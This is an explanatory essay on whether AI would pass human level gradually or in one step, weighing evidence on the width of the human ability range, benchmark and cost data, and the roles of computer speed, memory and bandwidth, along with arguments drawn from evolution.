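# Would AI pass human level gradually or in one step? The part played by computers' speed and memory

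## What crossing human level means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that people need thought to do, such as playing chess, reading a contract, driving across a town or proving a theorem. Computers now do some of these things better than anyone alive, and others worse than most people. People have long disagreed about how AI goes from below human level to above it. On one view, AI stays far below people for a long time and then passes all of them, from the least able to the most able, almost at once. On the other, it moves through the range of human ability gradually, sooner in some fields than in others, so there is no single day on which it crosses human level.

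Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as able as a person on most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means a system far better than people on virtually all of them. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, and a short takeoff would leave little time to notice and fix mistakes.

A computer does some things enormously faster than a brain and can hold far more in memory, so it can be well ahead of people in one field and still behind them in another. It therefore can't be treated as a person with more or less talent, which complicates the whole dispute.

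### The human range

People differ a great deal in most abilities worth measuring. *The range of human intelligence*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, gives several examples. In one sitting of the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, a beginner is at around 800 and a world champion at around 2800. Putnam entrants and laboratory scientists are already well above average in their fields' skills, so the gap between an untrained person and the best must be larger. AI Impacts notes that some of the spread may come from training, or from skills that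 have little to do with intelligence.

The human range is the span of performance on a task from an untrained person to the best person alive, and human level is anywhere inside it. The date of "human-level AI" can therefore move by years depending on which person is used for comparison. For example, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person at sorting photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and three more years to match someone who had practised.

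The "human level" that an AI is compared with is sometimes the combined score of several people. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver sees a few examples, works out the hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. Two people tried the private puzzles of the first version and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle for the second version, and that at least two of them solved each puzzle in the final set. The human score of 100% on that version is therefore a group result, and a program that scored 90% might still do better than nearly every person in the group.

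The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human ability only looks wide to those inside it. In his view, human brains are almost identical compared with the brains of other animals, so on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein would be side by side. If so, an AI that had reached the village idiot's level would need only a little more engineering to reach Einstein's. AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide compared with the space below it, since on many tasks the weakest people can do next to nothing. But the survey also warns against using human differences to predict either fast or slow AI progress. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard or easy a better brain was to design. Similarly, breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but an engineer learns very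 little from that about how to improve it. Finding out how much engineering it takes to cross the human range requires checking the record of what programs did in each field.

### Gradual, sudden, fast

A discontinuity is a sudden advance far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate, and counts anything above ten years as substantial. Progress without such jumps is gradual.

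Whether progress is gradual doesn't settle how long it takes. Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, gives the example of computer-made faces. In 2014 a new kind of image generator produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 its successors produced faces that were close to photographs. This progress was very quick, but it was still gradual. No single project leapt ahead, and each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power.

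Writers on AI have long called gradual takeoff "slow", and the word has misled readers. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects smooth progress to bring powerful AI sooner than a late leap would. If AI improves smoothly, the systems at each stage can help build the next ones, whereas with a late leap AI gives little help until near the end. Smooth and slow would still mean different things even if that expectation proved wrong.

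Whether a jump appears also depends on which scores one plots. OpenAI's language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) went from 0% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020 to 5% in 2024. In December 2024 the company's new o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At the earlier rate of a little over one point a year, the rise to 75.7% would have taken more than fifty years. This looks like a clear discontinuity on a chart of OpenAI's models, but most of it disappears on a chart of the best score by any program. According to the same announcement, trial and error over simple programs could have solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier, and a combination of contest entries that used little computation had by then reached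 81% on a separate private set. OpenAI had also trained o3 on a large share of the public practice puzzles, which makes it harder to compare with the company's older models.

### Ability, value and awareness

People who argue about "the jump" often have different things in mind. They may mean a jump in technical ability (what a system can do in a test), in practical value (what its work is worth to somebody), or in public awareness of the other two. Each of the three could change abruptly or gradually.

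A steady rise in ability might produce a sudden rise in value. Boats that improve a little every year are useless for reaching the next island until, one year, they are good enough. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* responds to this argument with a hypothetical example. Suppose that guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets flew just over 500 metres a second, and that existing guns managed 100. Makers would then spend heavily to reach the higher speed, up to the point where the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it arrived, bullet speed would jump, but what a buyer got for the money would hardly change. So value for money might change more smoothly than ability. This argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts says it does not know how well the evidence supports it. It also seems to require that manufacturers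 can see the threshold coming, and AI developers may not be able to.

AI Impacts doubts that the level of human workers is a threshold of this kind, where a machine slightly worse than a person earns nothing and one slightly better takes the job. Workers vary, and so do the tasks within a job, so a machine would overtake different people at different tasks at different times. This argument assumes that the human range is wide, and AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the range turned out to be narrow in some ability that matters everywhere.

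Awareness can lag far behind both. "Reasoning" models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Yet Chollet and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that only about 7% of free ChatGPT users had ever used its "thinking" mode. They expected existing technology to take another five to ten years to spread, even among businesses. Someone who tries such a model for the first time sees the result of several steps at once, and may sincerely report a leap.

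### The capability profile

So far "ability" has meant ability at one task. A system's capability profile lists its ability at each of many tasks, compared with people's. The table shows invented profiles for three successive systems. The median person scores 100 on every line, and a score of 200 means doing twice as well as that person on some agreed test.

| Ability | System A | System B | System C |
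|---|---|---|---|
| Reading quickly and with understanding | 300 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Recalling facts | 150 | 400 | 900 |
| Writing a clear letter | 60 | 130 | 250 |
| Seeing what is wrong in a picture | 30 | 70 | 140 |
| Carrying a month-long project through | 5 | 40 | 100 |

System C is the first to reach the median person's level in every ability in the table. By the time its weakest ability gets there, it reads fifty times as well as the median person and recalls nine times as much. Every ability improves gradually, yet the first system to count as "human-level" has a mix of abilities very unlike a person's. A page by AI Impacts (2014) on what "human-level AI" means draws the same conclusion about real machines: the first one at least as good as people at every mental skill would be much better at many of them, and might strike observers as "very super-human".

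Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. System A averages 109, slightly above the median person, even though it is worse than that person at three of the five tasks and hopeless at one. The result also depends on which tasks are included. Without the month-long project, the "human level" label would first apply somewhere between B and C.

One could instead call a system human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is better at some tasks and worse at others. AI Impacts considers this definition but finds it hard to make precise. For example, a laboratory may pay more for a microscope than for an assistant, but nobody thinks the microscope has reached human level. AI Impacts also concedes that much of what people predict about human-level AI might come true of a machine like B, which doesn't qualify under the stricter definition.

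Researchers call an AI's profile jagged when it is far above people on some abilities and below them on others. Chollet and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their account, reasoning models do reliably well where their training material covers the subject thoroughly and a program can check the answers, as in competition mathematics, and they do worse elsewhere. People's reasoning doesn't depend on prior knowledge in the same way, so the two profiles have different shapes. Whether a jagged profile also leads to a sudden step in anything people care about depends partly on whether people can use the machine's strengths before it has lost its weaknesses.

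### At what price

A machine that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year has matched what the person can do, but it won't replace anyone at that price. AI Impacts therefore separates human level at any cost from human level at a human's cost. The first matters for questions about danger or about how people will react when such a machine exists, and the second for wages, employment and economic growth. Some definitions include cost. The surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts describes used one of these, defining "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that did every task better than people would not meet that definition if it cost more than they do.

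The two senses can differ widely, as results on the ARC-AGI puzzles show. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,560 a puzzle at its higher score, some nine hundred times as much, and about $26 at its lower score. A year later ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quoted at the time. That was about 1/390 of o3's cost at its higher score, though much of the reduction came from making fewer attempts at each puzzle, and it was still more than double what people had been paid.

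For longer work, the philosopher Toby Ord compared the cost of AI models with that of a software engineer at $120 an hour in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). Ord measured each task by the hours it would take a person. By that measure, o3 cost around $40 an hour at its cheapest and about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, while xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest. Ord suspected that the prices used for OpenAI's models were too high. The method probably also overstates the cost of long tasks, because it includes money spent partly on even longer ones. Even so, a record test result shows what is possible and is weak evidence of what people can afford to use.

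### Speed, memory and bandwidth

Four properties recur in accounts of how computers surpass people. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that includes all four under slightly different names. Serial speed is how fast a system performs steps that must follow one another. Parallel capacity is how many steps, or copies of itself, it can run at once. Working memory is how much information it can hold and use at once, about four or five items in people. Input bandwidth is how much information it can take in per second, which a machine can increase by adding sensors.

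The o3 result owed a good deal to two of these. For the higher score, the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and produced 5.7 billion tokens over a hundred puzzles. A token is the unit in which language models read and write, about three quarters of an English word, so the model produced some 43 million words per puzzle in under 14 minutes, more than any person could think through in that time. But with only six attempts per puzzle, the score was only about 12 points lower, so volume explains those last points better than it explains the rest of the score.

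For any field in which AI has entered the human range, we can ask how long it took to get from the level of an untrained person to that of the best, and how much of the result came from speed, memory or bandwidth rather than something more like skill. An earlier independent project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, began with the timing and shifted towards the advantages that programs have over people, mostly for practical reasons. For some tasks, researchers had only tested their programs against experts, so there was no record of progress through the lower part of the human range.

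## A human mind run faster: what speed, memory and bandwidth add

Suppose a computer ran a copy of someone's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does, faster than the original. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, calls such a mind a speed superintelligence. In a passage quoted by Milan (2024) in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that a copy running 10,000 times faster than a brain would finish a book within seconds and need only an afternoon for a doctoral thesis. At a million times the brain's speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

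A copy of a human mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience a year in about 53 minutes. In a four-hour afternoon it would experience four and a half years, about the time it takes to write a thesis. Bostrom's claim that a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet is less exact. A cup that falls one metre lands in just under half a second, which the copy would experience as about an hour and a quarter.

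The faster copy is still only as clever as the person it came from, with the same blind spots and the same small working memory. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called this "weak superhumanity", and thought that strong superhumanity would be something more. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Presumably they wouldn't, unless the structure of the dog's mind were also changed.

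A human copy has an advantage over the dog because people can write down what they learn and build on it. People developed algebra this way, with very little change in their brains. But algebra took a great many people, and a single copy would have to work alone. Vinge guessed that a fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of years for a mind running at a million times normal speed.

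Bostrom describes two other ways to exceed people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with someone looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, provided web pages also loaded ten times faster. Ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one.

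### What the fast mind would wait for

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, reviewed the physical limits on fast computation and found that communication is already close to its limit, the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of that speed, so when a question is sent to the far side of the world, the answer takes at least about a fifth of a second to come back. For a copy of a human mind running 10,000 times faster, that would feel like half an hour. People's slower pace would also hold up conversation. If a person paused for five seconds before replying, the copy would experience a wait of about fourteen hours.

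Physical work would be worse. If a robot arm takes one second to pick up a test tube, the copy waits nearly three hours of its own time, and if the cells in the tube need two weeks to grow, it waits more than 380 years. Better sensors would give limited help, because an instrument that samples more often catches less light in each sample, which makes its images dimmer and noisier. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world, but neither would make cells grow faster.

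According to *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the same series, the writer Kevin Kelly objects that faster thought can't speed up progress all that much, since progress soon has to wait for slower processes. How much this matters depends on the field. A mathematical proof needs almost nothing from the outside world, while a drug trial needs patients and takes months. Even in drug research, a sped-up mind would have centuries of thinking time to plan its next experiment, so it might need fewer experiments.

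Some jobs, though, are impossible without enough speed. Sandberg gives the example of a car's airbag, whose control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. The decision takes hardly any intelligence, and dedicated electronics could make it in the early 1970s, but a human driver is too slow.

### Brains and computers in figures

A factor of 10,000 is small compared with Bostrom's figures for hardware. In the extract that AI Impacts reprints, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast, at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom concludes that anything a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row. To recognise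 a face that quickly, the brain has to do an enormous amount at once.

Conscious thought doesn't seem to benefit much from the brain's parallel processing. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would give a player a powerful advantage.

Memory is harder to compare. A person's working memory holds four or five items, each of which can be a digit or a familiar face, and Bostrom warns that it would be misleading to compare their number with the capacity of a computer's memory chips. For long-term memory, Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit of about 50 terabytes from the number of connections between neurons. They think people use far less, because even someone who took in ten bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire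 less than four gigabytes.

The ten bits come from Zheng and Meister's survey of how much information people can act on. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys about 13. The record holder for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied it for 5.5 seconds beforehand. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the study phase works out at about 12 bits a second. Other measurements are higher, such as 28 to 45 for reading, so ten is only a rough figure, but the difference is negligible compared with the 1.6 billion or so bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

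The estimate covers only part of what a brain does, because it counts only differences that change the outcome of the task (Jiang, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). Pressing another key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't, and neither does the fine control of the fingers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Jiang considers it still an empirical question whether people also have a faster inner stream of plans that never reaches behaviour.

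If the estimate that a human mind handles ten bits a second is about right, speed and bandwidth are separate advantages. A copy run 10,000 times faster would finish a shelf of books very quickly, but it would still read them one line at a time. It would handle 100,000 bits a second, a thousandth of what a 100-megabit home internet connection carries.

A better connection might not help much either. Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, which makes brain implants, is meant to give people a high-bandwidth link to computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through the implant at about ten bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Jiang is more hopeful about moderate gains, especially for patients with damaged nerves, but expects further gains to be limited by how quickly a person can form and confirm an intention.

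### Why clock speed is not speed of thought

Even if computer parts are ten million times faster than neurons, a computer would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because one firing of a neuron and one tick of a processor's clock are different amounts of work. Zheng and Meister put the number of connections in a brain at about 10<sup>14</sup>. Suppose, generously, that imitating one second of brain activity takes only one clock cycle per connection. A processor with two billion cycles a second would still need 50,000 seconds, or about fourteen hours, to imitate that second.

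Published estimates of the computation needed are usually higher. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a range of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations a second to run a copied brain at normal speed. Running it at 10,000 times normal speed would take 10,000 times as many. An AI that wasn't copied from a brain might need far fewer, and Sotala cites guesses as low as 10<sup>11</sup>. Because the estimates vary so widely, we can infer very little about how fast a mind would run from the speed of its chips.

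The obvious remedy is to use more processors, but many tasks contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Sotala gives the standard formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a program's work can be divided among *n* processors, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 95% of a program's work can be divided among processors, a thousand processors make it just under 20 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Tasks differ a great deal in how easily they can be divided. Sandberg's example of an easy one is addition. To add eight numbers, four processors can each add a pair, then two can add pairs of those results, and one can add the last two, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity is harder to divide, because a computer needs their positions at each moment before it can work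 out the next.

Even when extra processors don't save time, they can let a computer tackle a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that this could give a mind a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running at once and more considerations in each decision. So a great deal of extra hardware might produce a mind that is only somewhat faster than a person's but can consider far more at once.

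Even a modest speed advantage may be enough to matter. Sotala notes that a mind running 10% faster than an equally able rival gains more than a month on it every year.

### Beyond speed

A copied brain sped up in this way would lack most of the advantages that people expect of AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists six that grow as computers become more powerful. The first is input and output speed, and the report mentions that current language models take in several books in seconds. Another is internal processing speed, which can come from faster steps in sequence or more steps in parallel. Working memory and memorisation could also far exceed a person's, and today's systems already memorise large parts of the internet.

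The other advantages on the list exist because a program is a file. It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it runs. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and start or stop the copies as needed. The copies can also pool their experience, either by training on one another's records or, if they are identical, by sharing the adjustments that training makes to each of them. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them.

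Sotala's older list has much the same entries for hardware and copying, but adds the ability of a digital mind to change itself. For example, it might replace one of its own methods with a better one, which can bring larger gains than better hardware. On one test problem in production planning, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster computers contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. Sotala also describes how a digital mind could avoid fatigue, by saving a copied brain while it is rested and motivated and going back to the saved version whenever the running one gets tired.

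Copies might also co-operate better than people do, although a commentary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, questions whether perfect co-operation is so straightforward. It also argues that a long list of advantages proves little until somebody shows that they are the right kind for the outcome in question. Exact copying multiplies only the skills a program already has, so a million copies that all misread the same sort of picture are no better at reading it than one.

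### The case for a narrow channel

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence disputes the assumption that more bandwidth makes for a better mind. Lawrence's *Living Together* (2017) defines the embodiment factor of an intelligence as

embodiment factor = compute power / communication bandwidth

A mind that could think but not communicate would be completely isolated. At the other extreme, a mind that could share every thought as it arose would hardly be distinct from the minds it shared them with.

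People are close to the locked-in end. If a copied brain needs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, Sotala's lower figure, and a person expresses ten bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, then a person performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations for every bit expressed. A computer of the same power on a 100-megabit connection would perform 10<sup>10</sup>, ten million times fewer. Both numbers are very rough, but the gap would remain wide even if they were off by a large factor.

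As Genewein and colleagues summarise the argument, the bottleneck forces people to build deep models of the world and of one another, and to think in a hierarchy of abstractions. Someone who can only get a few words across has to decide what matters and guess what the listener already knows. "The client is nervous" is useful to a colleague who can work out the rest. A machine that can send a full recording of the meeting doesn't need to summarise it, so it might never learn how. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) applies similar reasoning to culture. Because people can't transfer knowledge directly between brains, they have developed institutions that accumulate what individuals learn, and AI systems without that limit might lack this side of human intelligence.

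Language models complicate this argument because they learn from text in which people have already compressed what they know into abstractions. Genewein and colleagues think this training gives models at least some ability to reason with human abstractions, but consider it unclear whether that is enough. Engineers could also deliberately narrow a machine's channels if that helped. And the argument doesn't apply to the copied brain, which would keep its human abstractions at any speed. Still, the argument gives a reason to doubt that a machine with a person's abilities plus enormous bandwidth would be easy to build, since the bandwidth might interfere with some of those abilities.

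### When the last missing skill arrives

Zheng and Meister are much less cautious about machines. They think it clear that machines will excel at any task people now do, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". But more computing power isn't enough by itself, because a computer that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the task however fast it is.

For the same reason, some people expect AI to surpass human performance abruptly. AI Impacts calls this the uneven-skills argument. To replace a person at a task, a machine needs a minimum level of every ability the task requires, and its speed is of little use until it has them all. By the time it gains the last one, it is likely to be far above people in several others, like the hypothetical System C. All of those advantages then take effect at once, and the quality or speed of the work jumps.

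One can test this with a little arithmetic. Let *h* be the share of a job, measured in the time it used to take, that people still have to do, and let *s* be how many times faster the machine does the rest. The human part still takes *h*, and the machine's part shrinks to (1 − *h*)/*s*, so the whole job gets faster by

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law again, with people in place of the steps that can't be divided. The table shows the result for machines 50 and 10,000 times faster than a person.

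| Share left to people | Speedup if the machine is 50 times faster | Speedup if it is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 34 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 909 |
| 0 | 50 | 10,000 |

When people still do half the work, the machine's speed makes almost no difference, as the argument predicts. Automating the final 1% makes the job about a hundred times faster with the faster machine, but only about one and a half times faster with the slower one, which is hardly a leap. The argument is therefore strong only where the machine's speed advantage is very large.

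The pace of the speedup also depends on how the human share shrinks. If the share falls by one percentage point a year, from 10% to nothing, the speedup with the faster machine climbs from 10 to 99 over nine years and then reaches 10,000 in the tenth. If the share instead halves every year, the speedup roughly doubles every year until it nears the ceiling, without a jump in any one year. The need for people declines gradually in both cases, and the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

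The formula can overstate the speedup. It leaves out the time spent handing work back and forth, and it's easy to forget that time spent checking the machine's output belongs in the human share. Waiting for physical processes limits the speedup in the same way as waiting for people. If a laboratory spends 1% of its time waiting for cells to grow, its work can never become more than 100 times faster, even if no people are involved.

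AI Impacts replies that a machine rarely has to replace a person all at once. People can usually use its strengths while they supply what it lacks, so there is less left to gain from those strengths when the machine acquires the last missing skill. Drivers already navigate by computer, so cars won't suddenly get better at finding their way when computers take over the steering. A computer's memory is also easy for people to use, since anyone can search a database. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

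But AI Impacts grants that this doesn't work for every advantage, and gives speed as the exception. If a computer is very fast but can't drive safely, there is no way to give its speed to a human driver and still rely on the driver's steering. The difficulty seems to depend on how often the task needs a person's judgement. If someone sets a question and checks the answer an hour later, the machine can run at full speed in between. A driver has to judge the road every second, so the whole job goes at the driver's pace. A car can still use a computer's speed before the computer can drive safely, as it does in the airbag, but only for a decision that doesn't need the driver at all.

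AI Impacts also objects more generally that any new process replacing an old one should show the same pattern of uneven skills. Such replacements are common, but large discontinuities are rare. It therefore considers the argument answered unless it has overlooked a series of such jumps in other technologies, or there is some special reason to expect one with AGI. A speed advantage of many thousands of times that people couldn't use until AI gained one small missing skill would be a fairly good candidate for such a reason.

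## Human evolution and past technologies as precedents

AI Impacts bases its general objection to the uneven-skills argument on the history of technology. People who expect a jump cite human evolution, in which small changes over millions of years turned ape brains into human brains, and humans went on to land on the moon.

### The narrow-band argument

Yudkowsky's diagram placing the village idiot next to Einstein appears in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, where he adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

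In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom used the diagram to forecast that AI would not stop at human level. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. It would then pass Edward Witten, a leading physicist, "a few moments later".

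The argument for this forecast is roughly that all human brains have the same parts, so Einstein's can differ from the idiot's only in minor tuning. A chimpanzee's brain has those parts too. The most obvious difference is that a human brain is three or four times larger, yet humans achieve immensely more. In his talk, Bostrom compares Witten with Kanzi, an ape who mastered 200 symbols. A modest change to a brain can therefore enormously increase ability. Human brains differ from one another even less, so the range of human ability must be narrow, and AI developers would cross it quickly.

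The last step of the argument also assumes that a small difference in design takes little work to achieve, which may not be true. If each slight improvement took developers ten years, they could spend a century inside a very narrow band.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more cautious version in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They focus on threshold effects, in which a small change in ability causes a large change in outcome. Their example is a lump of uranium, where neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, but grows exponentially if the average is slightly more than one, although the individual neutrons are no different.

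Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that our ancestors crossed a threshold in intelligence, but don't claim to know what it was. It could have been language, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked. Because nobody knows, nobody can tell by looking at an AI model how close it is to a threshold of its own. Perhaps today's models lack only a good long-term memory. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their main claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is. They cite the possibility of thresholds as a reason to act early.

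This version is harder to refute than Bostrom's train, but it also predicts less, because a threshold that nobody can identify in advance is compatible with any amount of smooth progress beforehand. Size is one candidate that people can measure, but size alone doesn't look promising. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years. That was far more than the size difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's, yet GPT-4 was still well below people at many tasks. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky thought that people differ from chimpanzees mostly in the brain's algorithms. He reasoned that evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough.

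### Good and bad copies of one design

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), accepts that human brains are nearly identical in design but denies that this is much evidence about AI. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which can't yet keep up with the slowest car in the yard. If the home-made car reaches two miles an hour, that doesn't mean it will soon reach several hundred. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which somebody could mend in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. By contrast, the first car that could do two miles an hour was about two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car.

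Harmful mutations could be like the broken fuel tank, so an exceptionally able person might just have a less damaged copy of a design that everyone shares. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can look very much like a living one. AI reached the level of a dead person long ago, and that didn't mean it was about to surpass living people. A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was the point, since brains can have similar structures and still differ in the ways that matter.

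The same reader asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of the same design. Grace thought this unlikely, since it would be strange for a field with so much effort behind it to have an excellent design but only broken copies of it. AI Impacts similarly argues that if extra computing power brought unusually large gains, developers would be using enormous amounts of it long before AGI.

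Grace's reply removes one reason to expect a quick crossing without giving a reason to expect a slow one. Grace also grants that if a typical mutation did about as much harm as a typical design improvement does good, we could learn something about engineering from the differences between humans.

### How wide is the human range?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that programs had spent decades within the range of human ability in chess and other fields. He tried to reconcile the two in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but he still couldn't see why the difference between an average person and Einstein should be more than trivial compared with that between a mouse and a person.

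One of Alexander's ideas was that evolution didn't build brains for chess. If a powerful computer is locked so that it only runs Minecraft, its user can build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it will manage only a couple of operations a second. A weak chess player's brain may be similarly restricted, and the player may be nearly as bad as it is possible to be. That would make the human range wide in chess without making it wide in general. Alexander saw that driving doesn't fit this explanation. Evolution did build brains to recognise objects and move around them, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

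He also considered whether the cars had what researchers now call a jagged profile. They had far better reflexes than people but coped far worse with ice or animals in the road, so perhaps they weren't at any one level. Still, he found it odd that such mixtures so often average out within the human range.

He thought the best explanation was that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project reached chimpanzee level after five years and kept gaining four points a year, it would match the village idiot seven and a half years later, and Einstein about 37 years after that.

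The numbers are invented, and biology doesn't provide better ones. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with its body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (five points against two). Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range of 450 is not much smaller than the gap of 550 between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's. Brain size is a poor measure of ability, though, since Yudkowsky gives its correlation with general intelligence as about 0.3, which would account for only about 9% of the variation in intelligence between people.

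A wide range of human intelligence isn't entirely reassuring either. Alexander reasoned that if evolution took our ancestors so far beyond other apes in so short a time, intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He pointed out that this took about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with the models of 2024. Five years is quick by the field's standards, but much longer than the few moments forecast in Bostrom's talk.

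### What evolution selected for

The gap in achievement between people and chimpanzees may also be a poor guide to how much their brains differ. AI Impacts points out that evolution favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard it isn't clear that people are so far ahead of earlier hominids. Yudkowsky agrees that evolution didn't select for scientific ability. He writes that people are adapted to hunt deer and then argue for a larger share of the meat, and that it is amazing Einstein could do physics with such a brain.

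Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that a mind designed for science could go far beyond Einstein, while AI Impacts infers that the leap in achievement was a by-product. If evolution had been selecting for physics, there could have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did physics somewhat worse than people do. Both may be right, since Yudkowsky's point is about how capable AI could become and AI Impacts' is about whether it would pass through intermediate stages. AI developers test their systems on physics and programming and pay for small improvements, so they are more likely than evolution was to produce those stages.

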